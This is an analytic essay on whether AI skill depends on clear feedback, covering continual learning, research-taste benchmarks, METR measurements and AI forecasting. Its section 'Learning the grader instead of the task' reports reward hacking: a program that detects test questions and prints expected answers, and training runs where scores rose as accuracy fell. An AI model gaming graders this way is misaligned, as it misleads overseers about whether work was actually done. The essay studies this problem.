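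These models lacked a sense of proportion, which experienced managers presumably get from having ordered too much and too little in the past. Deb and Krishnan did not train the models on the task, and stronger models have appeared since. If machines can gain useful experience of their own, a model that had practised on thousands of simulated importers should do much better. Training such a model would be a good test of this view, especially if it were then evaluated on a real importer.

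### Learning on the job

Most workers keep learning after they start a job, but released models normally don't, because their weights stay fixed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this greatly limits their usefulness. In a summary that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel says that large companies have been slow to rebuild their work around language models because it is hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of them, not because their managers are stodgy. He considers the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience during use, a huge bottleneck.

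In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel uses this to argue against the current kind of training. AI companies pay for practice settings in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, whereas people don't need to rehearse with every piece of software they might use. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AI that can do everything people can do is not close.

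The first half of the argument seems too strong. Medical students practise before they see patients, even though they go on learning afterwards, and a developer who teaches a model Excel once has taught every copy of the model. The second half is better. No developer can build a practice setting for each hospital that includes details such as its pharmacy hours and which consultant is difficult. Mowshowitz replies that once he works out how to make an AI do something, it stays done. That is an advantage over training new staff, but a smaller one when the job keeps changing.

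People who build these systems disagree about how hard the problem is. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. At the end of 2026, developers still normally release models with fixed weights, so whether Douglas was right depends on whether saved notes count as a solution.

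Notes have improved. *When Memories Get Good*, a forum essay, describes how earlier models brought saved notes into conversations where they didn't belong. In its author's experience, Kimi K2.5 always brought up an irrelevant note about an apple, whereas Claude ignored it. The essay predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make this rather mundane form of continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. But a note can hold only what someone has put into words, and it is easier to write down that the port took eight weeks to clear last time than how much to order next time.

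Other companies want models to learn by changing their weights. The founders of Engram, a start-up, told Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* podcast that their models are "always training". The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that such methods may be closer than most people assume. Developers may still hesitate to use them because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from the weights, whereas a harmful note can be deleted.

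Either method would let a model retain what it learns, but neither ensures that what it learns is right. Tetlock's political experts had 12 years to learn on the job, but this did not make them better forecasters. A model that updated itself every night would have the same trouble with political forecasting unless someone told it which of its forecasts had come true.

### Learning the grader instead of the task

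Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, which may not be what the developer wanted. Suppose the eight attempts are computer programs, and a program scores 1 if it passes a set of tests. Two pass. One solves the problem, and the other detects the test questions and prints the expected answers. Both get an advantage of +1.73. If the trick works every time and trying to solve the problem works only sometimes, further training will probably favour the trick.

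*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training small models, describes a run in which the score rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma could spot the fall only by measuring accuracy separately from the score. In another case, a search agent found ways to exploit a score with several parts, and Verma solved this by making the other parts depend on whether the answer was correct. This solution is sensible, but it requires someone to know the correct answer.

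The problem is worse where the thing that matters is hard to measure. Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could learn from signals such as a user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep. These signals are grounded because they record what happened, but improving a grounded signal can still harm the patient. For example, a model rewarded for reducing the number of irregular heartbeats would have learned to prescribe the drugs that reduced them but killed people.

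Silver and Sutton answer that people can keep correcting the reward. Users would report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust which signals it pursued, much as managers change a target when they see staff gaming it. They accept that this is not guaranteed to work. It should work when users can tell that something has gone wrong, as they can with a bad cake, but neither the heart patients nor their doctors could tell.

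### Results that are slow, rare or expensive

Silver and Sutton write that the world offers plenty of signals to learn from, including profits, exam results and energy use. Scale AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the matter, replies that signals of real success can be infrequent, late or hard to interpret. Silver and Sutton concede that nobody can complete a drug trial overnight, and think such delays may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself.

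Rare cases are less of a problem for a model than for a person, because many copies can work at once and pool their cases. But adding copies doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes. Verma's training run would have taken 1,302 years if each of its 1,302 steps had needed a year to produce a score. By the time a developer learned how this year's takeovers had turned out, it would probably have replaced the model that advised on them.

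Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using old cases whose results they already know, as researchers have done to train forecasting models on real events. This suits forecasting because a forecast seldom changes the event. But a medical record shows only how the patient did on the treatment she received, so developers can't use it directly to score a model that would have chosen a different one.

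A simulator can score every choice and run through 26 weeks of orders in far less time. What a model learns there will carry over to a real business only if the simulator resembles that business. AlphaZero didn't have this problem, because its practice games of chess had the same rules as any other game of chess. In *STOCKTAKE*, ports become congested with fixed probabilities that Deb and Krishnan chose, and a model that practised there for long enough would learn those probabilities even if real ports behave differently.

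Trying things in the real world avoids this problem, but mistakes there can have serious consequences. Schmied and colleagues improved their model's exploration by giving it an extra point each time it tried a new button. Hospitals would not reward doctors in the same way for trying new treatments. They do compare treatments in clinical trials, with the patients' consent and when doctors have real doubt about which is better. A model could learn a lot from such trials, but only as fast as hospitals can run them.

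## Whether AI research skill holds up when feedback is slow or unclear

AI research is useful for comparing these views because some of its results come within hours and others take years. A researcher who changes the training data of a small model can find out the same day whether the model improved. It may take years to learn whether she picked a problem worth solving, and her colleagues may still disagree about it then.

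If the feedback view is right, models should do much worse at the parts of this work with slow feedback than at the parts with quick feedback, and the gap should last as long as the feedback stays slow. The gap should instead close as models become more capable if the intelligence view is right.

Research skill here means research taste, the ability to choose problems, design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Until recently hardly anybody had measured it separately from programming, although a model with no research taste can still write perfect code for a pointless experiment.

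### Eight problems and 24 experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the parts of research taste that give quick results, namely designing and interpreting experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research problems, on topics such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and they keep them secret so that no model can train on them.

They did publish one similar problem that they had not used. The task is to choose 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5 billion tokens of unsorted web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the chosen text, and the score depends on how well that model predicts good writing in each language, with all languages weighted equally. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, as well as a lot of spam and cookie notices. Giving each language an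 equal share would mean using every Zulu page between four and five times, and whoever chooses the text has to judge whether that does more good than harm.

Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two roles to separate taste from programming. The "researcher", either the model they are testing or a human expert, describes an experiment in words. The "coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the results without suggesting what to try next. The researcher reads the report and proposes another experiment, and they continue until they have used 40 hours on one specialised chip. After each attempt at a solution, the researcher sees a score on one set of data, but the final result depends on a second set whose scores the researcher never sees.

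The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field before starting. They used the same coder as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard. This standard is hard to beat because each model is judged on the average of its six attempts.

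Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the "compute multiplier":

multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a score / hours the model needed to reach the same score

They compare how long the model and the expert took to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, and the expert took all 40, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes after 40 hours with a score that the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. They combine the problems with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one problem and 0.25 on another average to 1.

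### Twice as fast and slightly better

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3, roughly equivalent to matching the best expert's result in 17 hours instead of 40. The 95% interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because there were only eight problems and the multipliers varied greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one problem, but leaving it out for everybody makes almost no difference. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

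Progress has also been fast. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier for leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

Final scores have improved much more slowly. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14. Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant acceleration in these scores, which have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. The two results are compatible because improvements get harder to find once the easy ones have been made, so a model that catches up with the expert in hour 17 may gain little in the remaining 23 hours.

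Opus 5.5 was about twice as fast as the experts and finished slightly ahead, so it would be misleading to say it has more than twice their taste, although Jaffe and Sherburn define the term that way. The speed is valuable to a company that is short of chips. The final scores matter more to someone hoping for results that no expert would have reached, and they show steady progress with no sudden jump.

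Thinking for longer seems to replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a version of Opus 5.0 that had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. It began to write down numerical predictions in advance, along with the results that would make it abandon an experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so it may not have been more efficient.

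AI models are still far from predicting results so well that researchers would not need experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. Guessing that each score will match the previous one gives an error of 0.61 on their scale. A perfect predictor would still have an error of about 0.21, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different results. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and if the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

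### When nobody supplies a score

The main results come from a kind environment, where scoring usually took less than ten minutes and involved little luck, so they are weak evidence about research where feedback is slow or misleading.

Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made harder versions of four of the problems. The researcher knew that a hidden test would decide the final score, but didn't know how it worked and saw no scores along the way. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5, an older model, fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither fall is statistically significant, and the data for Opus 5.0 are consistent with anything from no loss of efficiency to a loss of four-fifths. The experts attempted only the ordinary versions, and presumably they would also have done worse without scores.

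Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when the models could see scores (1.12/0.14) and about 9.5 times as efficient when they couldn't (0.54/0.057). Losing the feedback seems to have hurt both models, as the feedback view predicts, but Opus 5.0 kept its full relative advantage, as the intelligence view predicts.

One reason may be that the newer model was better at making its own feedback. Both models built a substitute test in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly built its tests from its own training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Human researchers also invent measures of progress, and the quality of a measure depends a good deal on how well they understand the problem.

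Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was meaningful. Training the same model twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, a researcher who tries 20 useless changes and picks the best can expect it to look nearly two points better than it is. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

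Statistics textbooks recommend repeating experiments, and Fable 5.1 could surely have explained why. Its failure to repeat them looks like another case of the knowing-doing gap. Repeating experiments may also be a habit that people acquire after an exciting result has disappeared on the second attempt.

Neither the models nor the experts invented anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the models' final solutions by whether they tuned a known method, combined several, changed part of one or contained a part that did not exist in the published research. None fell into the last category, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' solutions didn't either: 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned one and 8% changed part of one. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for much invention, and carefully combining known methods was enough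 to win.

### Choosing between research ideas

In TasteVal, someone else has already chosen the problem. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something closer to choosing a problem in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers in the field to score them from 1 to 5. They then tested whether models preferred the same proposals as the researchers did.

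When the researchers worked alone, their preferences matched about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The preferences they held strongly after discussion matched those of researchers in a different pair 68% of the time. Keeping only proposals whose scores differed by at least two points raised agreement to 77% and left 92 comparisons.

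Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers' choices on 60% of these comparisons, or about 55 out of 92. Guessing would get 46, and the researchers' own rate would give 71. Almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at practical computer tasks.

Disagreement among the researchers lowers the score that even an excellent judge could get. Suppose that one of the two proposals really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

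agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% implies that p is about 0.87, so someone who always picked the better proposal would match the researchers only 87% of the time. On the same assumptions, a model that matches them 60% of the time picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. Disagreement among the researchers therefore explains part of the gap between 60% and 100%, but not why the model did worse than they did.

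The calculation fails if the researchers make the same mistakes. They belong to one fairly small field, read the same papers and may share fashions about what is worth studying. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. TASTE is quite a good test of whether a model shares a community's taste but, like the comparison with economists' votes, it can't show who is right.

Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions. When two proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal kept to the question. A researcher may prefer a proposal that strays from the question but is more likely to lead to a discovery.

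### Designing tests and judging arguments

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has compared their performance on work that is easy to check and work that is not. Its best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

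METR also had models design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers then scored the tests. Designing a test is hard because one that looks sensible can turn out to be useless, for instance because models can pass it by a trick. Designers often discover the fault only after several models have taken the test.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful. The article also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 have reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true, because a design can be competent and still be of no use to people with better ideas. If both are accurate, the designs improved considerably in a year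 without becoming good enough to use.

Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The November task was probably the same as, or similar to, one that METR (2026) used to test Opus 5.5 in September. That test used LMCA, a collection from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research of more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts score each argument, and the test compares a model's scores with theirs.

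Feedback on this work is very poor, since philosophers have argued about some of these questions for centuries. Yet scores on LMCA have risen steadily for three years. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, calculates that models will match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on their other hard-to-score tasks. But Matt Putz, one of those colleagues, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

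These results count against a strict version of the feedback view, in which skill comes only from clear feedback, such as whether code runs. Models are improving at judging arguments, even though no comparable check exists for whether their opinions are right. However, people can train a model to agree with experts' opinions, and Redwood's test gives higher scores for that agreement.

### Research tasks inside AI companies

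AI companies have better evidence than any of these tests provides, because their staff give models real research work every day. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Success depended greatly on the type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

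Whether someone can check the result does not seem to explain the order of these two tasks. A computer can test code, whereas someone who monitors a training run has to judge whether an odd-looking graph means trouble. But most odd-looking graphs have familiar causes, while code for serving models has to fit into a large system that the AI writing it may know little about. Some faults in that code may appear only when millions of people use it, so feedback can be slow even when the work can be tested. Familiarity with a particular company may matter as much as feedback does.

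A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a time horizon of roughly three hours, a ninth of the 27 hours that METR measured. The comparison is crude, because the models and tasks differed, and a job that takes OpenAI's staff three hours might take an outsider several days. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison using a stricter standard, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. He finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

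Naam's figures are good evidence of the evaluation gap between tests and real work. They are weaker evidence that models are failing to improve at real work, because OpenAI's success rate on tasks of a given length doubled in seven months. Also, if staff see that an agent can manage the easy three-hour tasks, they will probably give it harder ones, which would hide some of the progress.

Another way to judge AI research skill is by the speed of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR spent time inside Anthropic and concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own work on AI research. But METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed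 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even if the estimate is correct, it doesn't show that the models have research taste. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing and running code, and a model starts doing all of it instantly. The researchers would then work twice as fast, but people would still choose every problem and experiment.

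### Why open-ended work lags behind

A lack of feedback is the obvious explanation, because reinforcement learning needs scores and models did worse in TasteVal when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores.

Companies may also have put less effort into this kind of work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and noted that AI companies had targeted both. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools. A computer can score these problems, so missing feedback doesn't explain the result. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused on training models to work without tools, although it had too little earlier data to be confident.

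TasteVal provides some evidence on the other side. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that companies have not yet trained models directly to design experiments. If so, the models' sharp improvement since December 2025 was a by-product of other training, as one would expect if general intelligence matters most. Companies don't publish what they train on, so this is hard to check.

It is difficult to separate the effects of effort and feedback, because companies put their effort where scores are easy to get. They could pay researchers to rate thousands of proposals and train a model on the ratings. If the model's judgement improved only as measured by researchers' ratings, it would have learned what researchers like. A better experiment would be to carry out a random selection of the proposals, including some that everybody disliked, and see whether the model predicted which ones worked. This would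 be expensive, but much less so than letting a model choose research directions for a whole company and finding out later that it chose badly.

Some of the apparent gap may come from disagreement among the experts scoring the work. Such disagreement probably matters a good deal for philosophical arguments, and it would matter even more for TASTE if Baig and colleagues had not removed the comparisons that researchers were unsure about. But it can't explain models' failure to repeat experiments, or a 25% success rate on code that OpenAI's staff needed.

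Missing feedback therefore seems to explain a fair amount of why models do worse at open-ended work, and a lack of training effort probably adds to the gap. This may not stay that way. In TasteVal, the newer model's lead over the older one was just as large without scores as with them, and the test designs that METR's staff could not use were still much better than those from a year earlier.

### Whether the gap is growing

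In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do.

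Todd thinks arguments of this kind confuse being worse at something with failing to improve at it. He estimates models are a couple of years behind on work that is hard to verify, and expects them to catch up with people on that work too. He accepts that models may be improving more slowly at research taste, judging arguments and creative writing than at most skills.

Both descriptions could fit the same facts. Suppose that the time horizon on checkable tasks is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, and that open-ended work follows the same path exactly two years later. Two years contain about 6.7 doublings, so the time horizon for open-ended work is now about 16 minutes. In a year, the two time horizons would be about 270 hours and 2.7 hours. The difference between them would have grown from about 27 hours to almost 270, which looks like a growing chasm, but open-ended work would still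 be two years behind, and its time horizon would also have grown tenfold.

The disagreement is real if open-ended work improves at a slower rate, because it then falls further behind every year. At a doubling time of 14 months, going from 16 minutes to 27 hours would take almost eight years. The available measurements don't show which rate is right. TasteVal's fast trend comes from problems that can be scored quickly, and even on those its final scores doubled about every 14.6 months. The LMCA trend covers three years and one type of judgement, and METR's test-design task has shown little more than a change from one side of a threshold to the other.

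Todd also argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods should still work on tasks that take longer to check. This is true of a task that takes a week, but a choice of research direction may take five years to prove right or wrong, and a company that started collecting such results today would have its first batch in 2031. His other argument is that skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are harder to check. TasteVal supports this somewhat, because Opus 5.0 built its own tests when nobody gave it scores.

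He adds that researchers might discover a much more efficient way for models to learn, and that AI could help find it because the results of that search can be checked. A company can measure whether a new method lets a model learn programming from fewer examples, but it would take much longer to find out whether the method also teaches the model which problems are worth years of work.

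## Forecasting, and whether models know how much they know

Anyone can score a forecast of next month's election once the result is in, whereas it may take years to find out whether a researcher chose a good problem. Forecasting otherwise resembles the open-ended work that is difficult for models. No procedure gives the answer, the evidence is incomplete and often contradictory, and the forecaster has to decide which parts of it matter. Cheating is also hard, because a model's training data can't include the outcome of something that hasn't happened yet.

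Forecasters usually give a probability instead of a yes or no, so their records show both how much they knew and how well they judged the limits of their knowledge.

### Marking a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

(p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

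Exaggerating does not pay. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give the standard proof. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who says p will score on average:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first part is zero only if the forecaster says q. So even a perfect forecaster averages 0.16 on events that have an 80% chance of happening.

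Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, is only part of a good score. Suppose that 50 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A second forecaster says 80% for half of the events, of which 40 happen, and 20% for the other half, of which 10 happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.16 because she can tell which events are likelier. A third sorts the events as she does but says 95% and 5%. He scores 0.1825, which is 0.0225 worse than her score, because he is overconfident.

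### Superforecasters

Philip Tetlock found that political experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than giving every outcome the same probability. He had begun to doubt experts in the 1980s, when respected analysts of the cold war disagreed so fundamentally that he wondered what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

From 2011, US intelligence agencies sponsored tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events and received Brier scores. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team. Each year they grouped the most accurate 2% of their forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into teams. If these people had just been lucky, most of them should have fallen back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters* (2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate two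 years running, and concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

In *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), less than an hour of training in how to reason about probabilities improved volunteers' Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Practice and mental ability also helped, largely independently of each other, which suggests that neither makes the other irrelevant. These results support the feedback view, because years of political work without scores had not made Tetlock's earlier experts any better.

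### From clearly behind to roughly level

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, compares models with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test with a round of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them from public records, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots in a particular 30-day period than its 30-day average over the past year. The other half, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and similar sites. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so if a contract that pays one dollar has a price of 60 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 60%.

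In the first results, from 2024, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121, according to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov. The best models scored about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on the market questions and 0.136 when they could not.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger published an update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, in autumn 2025. They adjusted the new scores for question difficulty, which makes them hard to compare with the earlier ones. Superforecasters scored 0.081, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.131. They projected from a linear trend that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The statistician Nate Silver had recently guessed that this would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had guessed one or two.

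The superforecasters were still clearly ahead of AI systems in April 2026 on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) puts them at 80.3 and the nearest AI system at 75.8, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the start-up Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall,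 according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*.

If this comparison is sound, the projection was about four months too cautious. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the Institute has to estimate how they would have done on the new ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a race that the superforecasters left two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it benefits if they stay ahead, but the Institute also says that its estimate becomes less reliable over time. The Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

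"Statistically indistinguishable" is also a weak claim. It means that the data do not rule out equal accuracy, and a smaller dataset is less likely to rule it out. The gap in Brier score between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was 0.02. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved questions to reliably detect a difference of that size between a forecaster and a market, and about four times as many to detect a difference of 0.01.

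The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving its professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best AI systems trailed a team of ten professionals by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The last difference is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the professionals each beat every AI system, so the best people may still be a little ahead.

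Opinion has changed with the results. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that makes AI forecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes further and says that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. The evidence suggests that the 2025 projection was about right.

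Alexander thinks it is less clear how models will do on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Most decisions depend on forecasts like this. A manager deciding whether to raise a price wants to know how sales will go either way, but she can later check only the forecast for the option she chose.

### With and without the market price

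A model that is shown a market's price can do well just by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the market's figure. Staying close to the price was a sensible way to get a good score, but it gave little evidence of how well GPT-4.5 could forecast on its own. The researchers therefore keep a separate ranking for models that see no prices and use no outside tools.

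Market prices are hard to beat. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though with some bias in highly consequential areas. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, including many versions of similar systems. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that 442 of them did worse than the price they were given and that none reliably did better, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close.

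A forecaster who is no more accurate than the market may still know something the market has missed, and then an average of the two will be more accurate than either. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) tested for such knowledge over 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It found almost none in the models, including the larger ones, but much more in the superforecasters on the single round for which their forecasts were public. One round is little evidence, but it suggests that two forecasters with similar scores can differ in how much they add to the market's forecast.

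Models do much worse without prices or news. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the wording of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the recent questions, a forecaster who knew only how often the answer was yes would have scored 0.216. The four Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 4.1 and 4.6) scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and the newer versions were no better than the older ones.

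Newer models do well when they can search for themselves. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, posed 287 questions as if the date were 1 July 2026. The models could search only pages published before then, and the search tool blocked prediction-market sites. Without searching, all eight models did worse than the market on the 54 questions that had a Polymarket price, by 1.8 to 10.8 points on the same 100-point scale. With searching, six came within 3 points of the market, some above and some below. They probably matched the market without copying it, although 54 questions are too few to be sure.

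A model's gain from searching depended mainly on how much it read. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it opened less than one page per question and improved by only 2.4 points with search. Kimi K3 started lower but was among the models that read the most, and it improved by 5.8 points, which brought it level with Opus 5.5. On this test at least, whether a model looked things up made more difference than its general ability.

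Forecasting as well as the best people still leaves a lot of error. The squared error of GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate model, was only about 31% lower than that of someone who always answers 50%. On about a quarter of the questions, the models on average did worse than they would have by always answering 50%, with or without search. A careful analyst should avoid some of the mistakes they made. Several models trusted a launch date relayed on social media over a newer official statement, and some applied one coin's production schedule to another. Other mistakes were harder to avoid, such as expecting a film to open well because nearly every published forecast predicted it would.

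### Training on resolved events

Developers can train a model to forecast in much the same way as they train it to do mathematics. They choose a question about an event whose outcome is known, show the model only information from before the event, and score the accuracy of the probability it gives. *Future-as-Label* (2026) and Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) both describe training on such outcomes.

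The outcome of a single forecast is less reliable feedback than the answer to a maths problem. A forecaster who correctly gives an event an 80% chance will still get a poor Brier score of 0.64 one time in five, so training sometimes penalises good reasoning. These unlucky results average out over enough questions, and past events provide far more questions than any person could work through.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a small Qwen model to correct GPT-5.1's forecasts. A model's forecasts may contradict each other, for example by giving a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than of winning by at least 1%, even though any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. For each question, the researchers generated several related ones and had GPT-5.1 forecast each separately. The Qwen model then learned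 to produce better probabilities from GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning. Its training rewarded accuracy on events whose outcomes were known and consistency between related answers, and discouraged large changes to the original forecasts.

On later questions, the corrected forecasts had a Brier score of 0.138, which was 9.3% better than the 0.152 for GPT-5.1's own forecasts. Averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts, with no training on outcomes, gave a 6.6% improvement, so much of the benefit may have come from using more than one forecast. But when an untrained model reconciled the forecasts, it removed all the contradictions and made accuracy 4% worse, so the small model does seem to have learned from outcomes which of the conflicting forecasts to rely on.

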